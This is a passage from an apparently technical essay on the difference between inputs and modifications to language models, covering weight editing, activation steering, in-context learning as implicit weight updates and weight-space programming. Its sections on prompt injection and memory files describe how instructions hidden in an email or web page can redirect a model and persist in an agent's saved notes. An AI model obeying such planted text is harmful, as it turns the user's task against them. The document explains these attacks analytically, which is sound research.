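The direction of the change, u, is always the same, and only the number rᵀk depends on the key. If this number is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0.1 for the Louvre, the Louvre gets a tenth of the push towards Rome. A weight edit can therefore be narrow only to the extent that other keys have little in common with the edited one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one pattern that an edit leaves in the weights to identify the edited layer, and the whole edited matrix to identify what kind of fact was changed.

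ROME does not change everything that follows from the new fact. According to the 2022 paper, a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same statement in reverse, so changing both takes two edits. *SUIT* (2025) used RippleEdits, a benchmark that measures such consequences, to test three newer methods on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, scored 19 per cent on facts that the edit logically implies and 22 per cent on unrelated facts that should have stayed the same. A later method, AlphaEdit, scored 21 and 60 per cent. All three scored zero on one type of question that combines two facts.

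Edited models can also respond to the wrong features of a question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated versions of the edited questions. The models gave the new answer almost as often as they did to the original questions, even though it was now wrong. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts. According to *KLOD* (2026), earlier studies found that models may forget previous edits as new ones accumulate, and that editing can harm general abilities such as reasoning.

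Changing the input sometimes changes a response more thoroughly than changing the mechanism does. Roi Cohen and colleagues found that stating a new fact in the context did better on their benchmark, RippleEdits, than the weight edits they tested.

### Adding a vector to the activations

An activation edit, which researchers also call activation steering, usually takes the form

h ← h + αv

where v is a vector that represents some concept and α sets the strength. The simplest recipe runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, a more elaborate recipe averages the differences over many pairs of prompts. Some methods add the vector at one token and others at every token.

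The weights and the text are unchanged, but h has a value that the text alone did not produce. In causal terms, this is a soft intervention, in which h still depends on the text but through a different equation. The electrode in the visual system was a similar case. The later layers, f₂, process the altered h as usual, so the edit is an unusual input to them, although it replaces part of the mechanism of the model as a whole.

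An activation edit can also be equivalent to a weight edit. Many networks have constant terms, called biases, among their weights. If a layer computes h = g + b, where b is its bias, then adding αv to h at every token gives the same result as changing the bias to b + αv. An engineer who leaves the edit on permanently can therefore store it in the weights instead.

Activation edits also overlap with prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures what a prompt does by running the model with and without it and subtracting the activations. Activations from some prompts can also transfer a task to another prompt. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes prompts with ten examples of English words and their Spanish translations. Shuffling the translations stops the model from doing the task. A vector that averages certain activations from 45 correct prompts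 can then restore this ability, although the examples in the text are still wrong.

The overlap between prompting and steering is only partial, because a prompt's effect on the activations varies from one token to the next, whereas most steering methods add a constant vector. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering had an average score of 90.8 for personality traits, and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1, perhaps because a single direction cannot supply knowledge that the context has not already activated. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a vector can also have no effect on some inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect.

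### What a prefix cannot change in an attention layer

A prompt changes only the input to a fixed model. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) looked at the attention layers for limits on how much a prompt can change what the model does. For each token, an attention layer gives the tokens it can draw on shares of attention that add up to 1, and mixes information from them in those proportions.

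Suppose that a token gives 0.6 of its attention to "salad", 0.3 to "fresh" and 0.1 to "the". An engineer then puts a learned prefix of one vector in front, and the prefix receives half of the attention. The other shares fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so "salad" still gets twice as much as "fresh". In general, if the prefix receives a share a, every other share shrinks by the factor 1 − a, and the layer's output becomes

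a·p + (1 − a)·t

where t is the output without the prefix and p is a vector that depends on the prefix but not on the text. A prefix can therefore pull the output towards p, but it cannot make "fresh" more important than "salad" in that layer. Changing the weights can.

Petrov and colleagues tested learned prefixes on small transformers. They trained one model to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 per cent of the time. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but a learned prefix never produced a correct descending list. Another model had learned four tasks, and did each about a quarter of the time when nothing indicated which one was wanted. A learned prefix could select any of the four with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

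Prefixes can combine skills that a model has already learned. A larger model had learned to sort and to add one to each digit, and a prefix made it do both in turn with 93 per cent accuracy. But a prefix could not make it count how often each digit occurred. In a comparable model, the prefix scored 0 per cent on the counting task, while retraining a small set of weights with as many adjustable numbers as the prefix scored 92 per cent.

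The restriction applies strictly only within one layer. The shift towards p changes what the next layer receives, which can change the attention there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes altered the attention patterns of language models considerably, especially when the prefix was long. This is compatible with the formula, since a long prefix can take most of the attention away from the text. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems, and that large models have a much wider range of skills for a prompt to draw on.

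### Models that a prompt can program

These limits largely disappear with suitable weights. Petrov and colleagues showed in 2024 that some weights let a transformer approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, given the right prefix. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) notes that a single attention head, the part of a layer that calculates one set of shares, is enough.

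*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for prompts made of ordinary tokens. It constructs one fixed transformer that can compute any computable function if the prompt describes how, much as Turing's universal machine does. The prompt is a list of simple instructions, such as moving one cell to the left on a tape or writing a 1. The transformer carries them out in order and writes down each step, which lets it recover the contents of the tape later. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a transformer built for the purpose, so it does not show that training would produce such a model.

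Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, use a transformer with one attention layer and random weights instead of specially chosen ones. For almost any such transformer and any function in a broad class of smooth functions, they can calculate a prefix, of the kind usually learned by training, that makes the output approximate the function. Each vector in the prefix represents one example of the function's value, and the attention layer averages the examples, giving more weight to those close to the query. More examples improve the approximation but require larger numbers in the vectors. The prefix contains everything specific to the task, but under the candidate answer it counts only as an input.

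Words are less flexible than vectors. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict coin flips, using coins with every possible probability of heads. An ideal predictor with this training, having seen h heads in n flips, gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(h + 1)/(n + 2)

Showing a model that predicts coin flips 100 flips with 20 heads prepares it for a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. It then gives heads a probability of 21/102, or about 0.21. But no series of flips can prepare it for a coin that is equally likely to be a 20 per cent coin or an 80 per cent coin, because flips that support one possibility count against the other, and an even mixture of heads and tails suggests a fair coin. Learned vectors did better than any tokens on the first task but could not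 solve the second, although retraining the weights could.

### Limits on prompts made of words

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves several limits on hard prompts, which are prompts made of ordinary tokens. In its theorems, a task is a list of queries with the desired answers. One prompt must work for the whole list, and its length may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the answers.

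Yu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, including when there is only one query and answer. This means that a proposed prompt is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. For the proof, they construct transformers for which finding a prompt amounts to solving a standard logic puzzle known to be equally hard.

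For certain sets of queries, every transformer has some set of answers that no prompt can make it produce with the required accuracy. The proof uses two queries whose outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the model cannot answer both correctly if the answers should differ.

Short prompts have too little influence on long answers. A prompt may strongly affect the beginning, but its effect fades as the model's own text accumulates. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 1,110 prompts of one to three symbols but a million answers of six symbols. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, these prompts can therefore produce at most 1,110 of those answers to a given query.

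Very long prompts have the opposite problem. "Describe Paris." and "Describe Tokyo." have the same length and the same last token. If a prompt is long enough compared with the answer and leads to a particular description of Paris, the model will be almost as likely to give the same description for Tokyo. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The required length depends on the transformer, and the theorem gives no figure for any commercial model. Commercial models often answer questions correctly after many thousands of tokens of context, so the problem may arise only at much greater lengths.

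Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's length can avoid both problems, at least with some transformers. Yu and colleagues also show that tuning a prompt requires a number of examples at least roughly proportional to the prompt's length. With fewer, the prompt may work on those examples and fail on new ones.

These limits are compatible with the result of Qiu and colleagues, who built a special transformer that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens. Yu and colleagues use the standard rule, which gives every token some attention. Together, the results mean there is no general limit on how much an input can alter behaviour when W is unchanged. The limit depends on the particular weights and on whether the input consists of words or vectors.

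### Whether a model reports an inserted concept

An activation edit gives h a value that the text did not produce, so a model might be able to detect the mismatch. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in 2025 (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). The researchers made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words and added them to the activations. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

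Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Some versions trained to refuse fewer requests gave many false alarms.

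The vectors produced no extra affirmative answers to unrelated questions, so they did not simply make the model say yes. But the instructions greatly helped the model detect injections. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection. In other trials the model denied detecting anything, but its answer showed the injection's effect. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it wrote that "the ocean remains calm".

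Another experiment tested whether a model treats an output as its own. The researchers put the word "bread" in the model's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When they also added a "bread" vector to the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and give a reason for it. The model's report is therefore not a reliable way to detect interference, because an edit can change the evidence the report depends on.

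*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the main experiment with 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, a model whose weights are public.

| Version of the model | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The original version answered yes about equally often with and without an injection, so its answers gave no information about whether one had occurred. The assistant version rarely reported an injection, but was right when it did. If half the trials in an experiment contain an injection, a "no" from this version would lower the probability of one only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

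The researchers traced detection to two groups of internal features. One group promotes the answer "no" unless it is suppressed by the other, which responds to many kinds of unusual activation. A different mechanism in later layers mostly determines which concept the model names. This separation fits with *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), where two other models gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials but often named the wrong concept after detecting an injection.

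### Instructions and data in one channel

People who use a language model to summarise an email usually think of their instruction as setting the task and of the email as material for it. *ASIDE* (2025) puts this in similar terms, with instructions determining the function and data serving as its input. The intended calculation is

summary = f_instruction(email)

but the model receives the instruction and the email as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the standard design marks where one stops and the other starts.

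This makes prompt injection possible, in which somebody puts text that looks like an instruction into material that a model will process. If the model follows it, the email has changed the task. For the bare model, the email is ordinary input, and W is the same. But the company that offers the summarising service may count its own instructions as part of the service, in which case the email has changed the rule by which the service works. Malicious software was likewise both an input to the chip and a modification of the word processor.

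Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure of how well models do this, and none of the models they tested scored highly. Better prompts and further training either brought little improvement or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* changes the model's design by rotating the vectors that represent data, so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in data such as an email. This helps a model avoid carrying out injected instructions, but somebody still has to decide which text to mark as data.

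### Notes in a memory file

An AI agent in the practical sense is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. The software may also let it save notes in a file and load them into the context of later conversations. If m is the content of the file, conversation number t works as follows:

yₜ = f(W, (mₜ, Cₜ), qₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ plus any note saved during the conversation

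Suppose a user mentions that they prefer metric units, and the agent saves this to a file. The next week, it gives a distance in kilometres where it would otherwise have used miles. The model's weights have not changed. It has only received one more line of text. But if we count the file as part of the agent, the earlier conversation has changed how the agent responds to every later question about distance. A bacterium changes in a similar way when it adds a piece of viral DNA to a stored list and afterwards cuts up matching viruses.

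The result of the removal test depends on what somebody removes. If an agent saves a note to a file and reads it in later conversations, the note's effect continues after the first conversation ends, as a modification's would, but stops when somebody deletes the note, as an input's would. The same is true of a harmful note. If the agent saves an instruction that somebody has hidden in a web page, the instruction can affect later conversations in which the agent never opens that page. Reinstalling the model's original weights would undo a ROME edit but leave this note in place. Deleting the file would remove only the note.

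## In-context learning: new behaviour from fixed weights

A language model can learn a task from its context, as well as facts or preferences. If the context contains the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "early", the model will probably answer "late", even though nobody has asked for opposites. Researchers first noted this ability, called in-context learning, in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

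In the notation y = f(W, C, q), the examples are inputs because they belong to C and W stays the same. Yet for the rest of the conversation, the model answers single words by a rule it did not follow before. More recent research on transformers has produced a theorem that shows how to replace a context with a change of weights. This seems to make the distinction between input and modification even less clear, although the replacement is more limited than it sounds.

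### Learning without changing a weight

Engineers knew long before GPT-3 that a network could learn with its weights fixed. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) considered recurrent networks, which feed some of their activations back into themselves and so carry values from one step to the next. They proved that such a network, with its weights fixed, can approximate the learning algorithms that normally change a network's weights.

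A network with a single weight is enough to show how this works. Suppose it computes y = w·x, and after each example a learning rule uses the correct answer t to adjust w:

w ← w + 0.5(t − w·x)x

If w starts at 0 and the network sees x = 1 with t = 4 three times, w becomes 2, then 3, then 3.5. The fixed-weight version stores w as a signal that circulates in a loop. Another part of the network, whose weights never change, computes the correction, and a further unit multiplies w by x. Both versions give the same outputs at every step, but in the fixed-weight version w is part of the state. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) write in *Fixed-weight on-line learning* that the weights encode the learning algorithm and the loops hold what the network has learned, much as short-term memory would.

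Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, treat a learning algorithm as equivalent to a dynamic system described by differential equations with fixed coefficients. Ashby's homeostat could likewise be described as either changing or fixed, depending on whether its switches were counted as part of the machine.

The designers of these networks needed to already have a learning algorithm to build in. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) instead used gradient descent to find one. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Earlier attempts to find learning algorithms automatically had relied on simulated evolution, which was practical only for small networks.

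Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that can hold a value for a long time. The network had to compute functions of two binary inputs, such as "and" or "exactly one". There are 16 such functions, and the target function changed after every 256 examples. The network also received the correct answer to the previous example so that it could learn from it.

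After training, the network needed only about ten examples to learn a new function. The researchers found that its memory cells identified each function with four on-off signals, just enough for 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. A larger network learned quadratic functions with six coefficients in about 35 examples. It also produced a signal that shrank over the course of a sequence. The researchers believed that the network used this signal to give early errors more influence, which sped up learning.

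The network learns in two ways. Training changes the weights, and therefore how the network learns, whereas a switch from "and" to "exactly one" changes only the memory cells. In the graph of the mouse on ice, the weights would correspond to g, the rule by which the mouse adapts its decision rule.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A transformer's attention layers have access to the whole context, so it does not need a loop to retain its examples. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers use this access to run gradient descent on the examples. They worked with linear attention, a simplified form without the step that makes the shares of attention add up to 1.

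Suppose the context contains two examples of a rule, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. Somebody using gradient descent might fit the formula y = w·x, starting from w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.2 and the usual squared error, one step gives

w = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2

and the prediction for 3 is 6. Linear attention multiplies the query by each example's x and uses the result to weight that example's y. With the same factor of 0.2, it gives

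0.2 × [(3×1)×2 + (3×2)×4] = 6

The two calculations agree for every query because they contain the same products in a different order. The learning rate happens to suit this example, and gradient descent usually needs many steps. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this argument and describes it as an existence proof, meaning that it shows suitable weights exist. In experiments, von Oswald's group found that small models trained on such problems arrive at something similar.

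Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi objected in 2024 that this is weak evidence about real language models. The earlier experiments had trained models specifically to learn from examples, while a language model acquires the ability from ordinary text. The weights in the constructions also looked unlike those of real models. Reordering the examples can change a language model's answer, but it doesn't change the sum above. When Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a language model trained on ordinary text, the two often behaved differently.

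Researchers also disagree about how much a model learns from its context. Dherin and colleagues recount an experiment by Sewon Min and colleagues (2022), who replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance did not fall dramatically. This suggests that the examples mostly show the model which of its existing abilities to use, rather than teaching it new ones. But Jerry Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do learn switched labels from the examples, so how much a model learns from its context seems to depend on its size.

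### A context that acts like a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues avoid most of these disputes by proving a result that holds for any weights and any text. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a feedforward network, which processes one token at a time and begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. For the rest of this derivation, W stands for that matrix alone.

Let a be the attention layer's output for the query alone, and a_C its output for the query with the context in front. The feedforward network then starts from Wa without the context and from Wa_C with it. The aim is to find a patch M, a matrix to add to W, that produces the second result from the first input:

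(W + M)a = Wa_C

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

Ma = W(a_C − a)

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

M = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

Multiplying both sides by a confirms this, because the factor aᵀa cancels and leaves W(a_C − a), provided a is not zero. Everything after this multiplication receives the same numbers as before and therefore gives the same output. The patch has rank one, like a ROME edit, and does not affect any vector at right angles to a.

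For a numerical example, let W leave the first of two numbers alone and double the second. Written row by row, W = [[1, 0], [0, 2]]. For query 1, suppose the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. With the context, the result is W(1, 1) = (1, 2). The context has added (0, 1) to the attention output, which W turns into (0, 2), so the formula gives

M = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

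W + M = [[1, 0], [2, 2]]

Multiplying the patched matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), the same as before, with no context present.

Query 2 uses the same context. Its attention output is (0, 1) without the context and (0, 2) with it, so the context should change the result from (0, 2) to (0, 4). The patch for query 1 leaves the result at (0, 2), because (0, 1) is at right angles to (1, 0).

| | No context | With the context | No context, patch for query 1 |
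|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Query 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |

In a complete transformer, each layer also adds its input to its output, so the context can affect the output without passing through the feedforward network. Dherin and colleagues account for this effect by changing a bias, which works like the vectors in activation steering. For a stack of layers, they modify the first layer so that it gives the next one the correct input, then repeat this for each layer above.

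### Checks on working models

Dherin and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained to continue linear functions from examples. Over 100 test tasks, the outputs with the context and with patches agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the proof to every position in the text and to a more accurate model of a standard layer, and confirmed it on a five-layer transformer.

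Many current language models lack the biases that the original proof uses. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* that other parameters can take their place. They tested this on Gemma 3, a family of Google models. One prompt was a request for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. The patched model received no prompt, and the researchers recalculated the patches for every token of the forecast.

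With 32-bit numbers, the patched model produced the same token as the original every time. With less precise 16-bit numbers, the share of matching tokens fell to 87.5 per cent, because one of the patches involves dividing by numbers close to zero. A more stable formula raised it back to 100 per cent. The method also worked when the context included an image, and on another model, Falcon.

### An update that the model never computes

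The model performs a different calculation from the patched one, which Dherin and colleagues say is "never performed on the hardware". Finding the patch requires knowing a_C, which comes from running the model with the context. Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that the equivalence does not show that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

The patch M also depends on the query, so unlike a parameter it changes from one query to the next and even from one token of an answer to the next. It is a change of rule that imitates an input by tracking the query, the reverse of the drug and filter example, in which an input imitated a change of rule by tracking the state. Each imitation works only if somebody keeps adjusting it, so neither shows that the two kinds of influence are the same.

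The theorem also does not show that the model has learned anything, because a patch exists even for a transformer with random, untrained weights and for a context of meaningless text.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patches as gradient descent. As the model reads more of the context, the patched weights move from W₀ to W₁, W₂ and so on, and each move has the form of a gradient step. They acknowledge that this form comes partly from algebra. If a single weight goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4, for whatever reason, one can call the first move a gradient step on the error −2w and the second a step on the error w, with a learning rate of 1. Any sequence of numbers can be described this way, as long as the error may change at each step.

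Their argument therefore depends on what the steps contain. Each step measures how much one more token changes the attention output, and for linear attention with suitable weights, the steps reduce the ordinary squared error. They also compared the patches with real training on the same examples. In a transformer that had learned to do linear regression, the patches and the training reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. This is some evidence of learning, though from a simple task. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the patches did not settle as the context grew, which may help explain why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

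### Storing a context for every query

To remove a context from the prompt permanently but keep its effect, an engineer needs a single weight change that works for all later queries. Kleene's s-m-n theorem guarantees that some program has the context built in, but not that the same network can store the context by adjusting its existing weights.

With linear attention, the context is easy to store. In the earlier example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) affect the answer only through the number 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2. Somebody could keep the 2, delete the examples and still answer every query correctly. In a full-sized model, each token has a key k, which determines how strongly a query draws on it, and a value v, which is what the query receives. The context then reduces to one matrix:

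S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

A query q gets the contribution Sq from the context, and S does not depend on q.

In 2024, Brian Chen and colleagues used this property to convert contexts exactly into weights, in transformers with linearised attention and extra bias terms to store the result. Dherin and colleagues report that Chen's group also proved exact conversion impossible in standard transformers. They present their own theorem as a counterpoint because it places the effect of the context in a standard transformer's feedforward weights. The two results are compatible because each of Dherin's exact patches works for only one query, while Chen's stored terms work for every query.

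The numerical example shows how a single patch can fail. The matrix [[0, 0], [2, 2]] happens to work for both queries 1 and 2. But suppose a third query has an attention output of (1, 1) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The correct result is W(1, 2) = (1, 4), but the patched matrix gives (1, 6). No other patch can get all three right, because the third query's output without the context is the sum of the other two. Any matrix that is correct for queries 1 and 2 must therefore give (1, 2) + (0, 4) = (1, 6) for the third.

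An engineer can still look for the patch with the smallest total squared error, which is [[0, 0], [4/3, 4/3]].

| | Correct result with the context | Result with the best single patch |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1.33) |
| Query 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 3.33) |
| Query 3 | (1, 4) | (1, 4.67) |

Dherin and colleagues calculated such compromises for a one-layer transformer, using between 1 and 100 sample queries. A patch calculated from few samples worked well on those queries but poorly on others. As the number of samples grew, the patched model's results on 100 new queries approached those of the model with the context.

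In *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025), Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues applied the idea to the smallest instruction-following version of Gemma 3 that Goldwaser's group had used, which has one billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Original model with the instruction | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
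| Spanish to English | 98 | 95 |
| French to English | 97 | 93 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79 | 48 |
| Looking up one of 32 invented entries | 100 | 91 |

The arithmetic patches needed only ten examples. The patches for invented entries were much less accurate on questions that differed in form from those used to calculate them. These patches had therefore captured the context's effect on one kind of question, while the context itself would still have been available for others.

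### Training or generating the change

Context distillation finds the new weights by training. The engineer runs the model with the context, records its outputs, and trains a copy to give the same outputs without the context. The training uses ordinary gradient descent and can change every weight in the model.

An approach that needs fewer computing resources is to train an adapter, a small set of numbers that modifies the existing weights. The usual kind, LoRA, adds a low-rank matrix. In the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a matrix in the feedforward network has 896 × 4,864 entries, or about 4.4 million. A rank-one change can affect every entry but takes only 896 + 4,864 = 5,760 numbers to specify.

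A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, can also produce the adapter directly. *WeightBench* (2026) places hypernetworks within a wider field that treats weights as data. An engineer trains the hypernetwork once, on many contexts, and it can then turn a new context into an adapter without further training. Like the thermostat's dial setting, the context is an input to one process, the hypernetwork, and determines a parameter of another, the language model.

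### Language models that write weights

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a general-purpose language model can read another network's weights and rewrite them without gradient descent. They called this weight-space programming. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in one reply and without tools, wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout. That network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

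*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes another result from the same report. The editing model changed 131,072 weights in a small language model, or 0.016 per cent of the total, and raised the small model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The paper cautions that a model may find such an edit by searching, without understanding what the weights do.

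*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tested whether this technique can replace examples in a context. Four leading language models, called editors, had access to Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 examples of a task, such as giving opposites or translating English words into French. The editors could run the small model up to 50 times but could not use gradients. The edited model then had to do the task with no examples in its context.

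Before editing, the small model almost never succeeded without examples. With the 16 examples in its context, it averaged 89.3 per cent. The finished edits averaged between 88.5 and 93.0 per cent, depending on the editor. Context distillation reached 88.0 per cent and LoRA 87.9. But some editors ran out of time on some tasks, and counting those attempts as they stood lowers one editor's average to 80.5. The editors had also already learned the tasks and often generated their own examples. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 92.6 to 81.0.

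In most attempts, the editor measured how the examples shifted the small model's activations and wrote that shift into the weights. The sparsest edits did this with a few units in the feedforward network. Each unit compares the activations x with a detector k and adds a vector v, which carries the task:

added to the activations ≈ (k·x)²v

If k·x is 1, the model gets all of v, and if k·x is 0.1, it gets about a hundredth of v. This keeps the edit from affecting unrelated text, but the detector mostly recognises the format of the question. In edits of this kind that worked, the largest units had a typical activation of 6.1 on their own task, 4.0 on other tasks in the same format and zero on ordinary text.

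The edits were therefore fragile. Skianis and Likas changed the wording of the test from "Input" and "Output" to a question and an answer.

| Method | Original wording | Question-and-answer wording |
|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the context | 89.3% | 89% |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 13% |
| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 31% |
| Rank-one change found by gradient descent | 88.2% | 48% |

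An observer who saw only the scores on the original wording could not tell whether the examples were in the context or in the weights, but could tell when the wording changed. The difference in scores partly reflects what the editors were aiming for. When Skianis and Likas told GPT-6 Astra that four wordings would count, its average across them rose from 32 to 78 per cent, but its score on the original fell from 93 to 84 per cent.

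They also tried a single-patch method based on the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, which averaged only 12.8 per cent. They say their version may not be a fair test of the method.

### A running state that is a weight matrix

In some networks, the state is a matrix of weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design in 1992. As *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) explains, gradient descent trains a slow network, which outputs the weights of a second, fast network. After training, the slow weights stay fixed, while the fast weights change as the input arrives.

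Imanol Schlag and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a transformer with linear attention already works this way. The matrix S, which stores the whole context, can grow by one term per token:

S ← S + vkᵀ

The network computes Sq for the next query q, exactly as it would multiply q by an ordinary weight matrix. But S starts from zero with each new text, so by the usual definition it consists of activations. This design is in practical use. Qwen3.5-0.8B, one of the models that Skianis and Likas edited, has linear attention in 18 of its 24 layers.

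Simple addition has a drawback. If a text first pairs a key with the value 3 and later corrects it to 5, a query for that key returns 8. Schlag and colleagues suggested subtracting what the matrix already returns:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the query now returns 5. The update is the learning rule from the fixed-weight network, w ← w + 0.5(t − w·x)x, with a matrix in place of a single number. It is also a step of gradient descent on the squared difference between v and Sk. The network computes this update, but it does not compute the patches of Dherin and colleagues.

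Yu Sun and colleagues took this further in 2024. In their design, the state is itself a small model, either a matrix or a two-layer network, and the program trains it a little on each part of the text it reads. They called these test-time training layers because the training happens while the model is in use. Their models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, kept predicting better as the text grew longer, while Mamba, a recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

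Whether such a layer changes its mechanism depends on which weights one means. The outer weights, which determine how the small model learns, stay fixed, so relative to them each token is an input that updates the state. Relative to the small model, each token changes the parameters. Here the computer stores both sets of weights, so an engineer could inspect either set, or reset the small model and leave the outer weights alone.

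Test-time training can also apply to the ordinary weights. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tested this with an eight-billion-parameter language model on visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. For each puzzle, their program made extra examples by transforming the given ones, trained a temporary adapter on them, and then answered. The model solved 53 per cent of the puzzles in a public test set. The solved examples enter the program as input, and the program uses them to change the language model's weights. It discards the adapter before the next puzzle, so the weights are the same after the whole test as before it.

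## Whether the distinction separates welcome intake from intrusion

When a program trains a temporary adapter on the examples in a visual puzzle, it changes the weights its language model uses, but nobody would call the puzzle an attack on the model. The candidate answer allows for this with its clause about the agent's own working. Research on agent boundaries offers two ways to make that clause more precise without mentioning what the agent wants. Andrew Critch measures how much information reaches an agent's interior without passing through its boundary. The other proposal, from the discussion under Lakin's post, is to check whether an influence makes a model of the agent predict less accurately.

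### Critch's boundary and infiltration

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the world at each moment into an environment, E, and a living system. The system has an interior, V, which Critch calls the viscera, and a boundary. The boundary has a passive part, P, which the environment mostly controls, and an active part, A, which the interior mostly controls. For a person, V might include the activity of the brain, P the state of the retinas and eardrums, and A the state of the muscles.

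Critch describes this boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a probabilistic model, so that someone who knows the blanket's values can learn nothing more about one part by observing the other. Critch's blanket is directed because influence passes inwards through P and outwards through A, and it is approximate because real boundaries leak.

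He calls the inward leak infiltration. At time t it is

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Infiltration is the number of bits that the environment reveals about the system's next interior and actions to someone who already knows its present interior, actions and perceptions. Critch then combines the values for different times, for instance by averaging them. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures how much information leaks out of the system.

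Suppose a chemical is present outside a cell in half of all minutes, at random. A receptor on the surface registers the chemical, and the interior then copies the receptor:

Vₜ₊₁ = Pₜ

Infiltration is zero because someone who knows the receptor's state can predict the interior. If a hole in the membrane let the chemical act on the interior directly, so that Vₜ₊₁ = Eₜ, infiltration would be one bit per minute. If the hole opened at random in a quarter of the minutes, infiltration would be about 0.14 bits.

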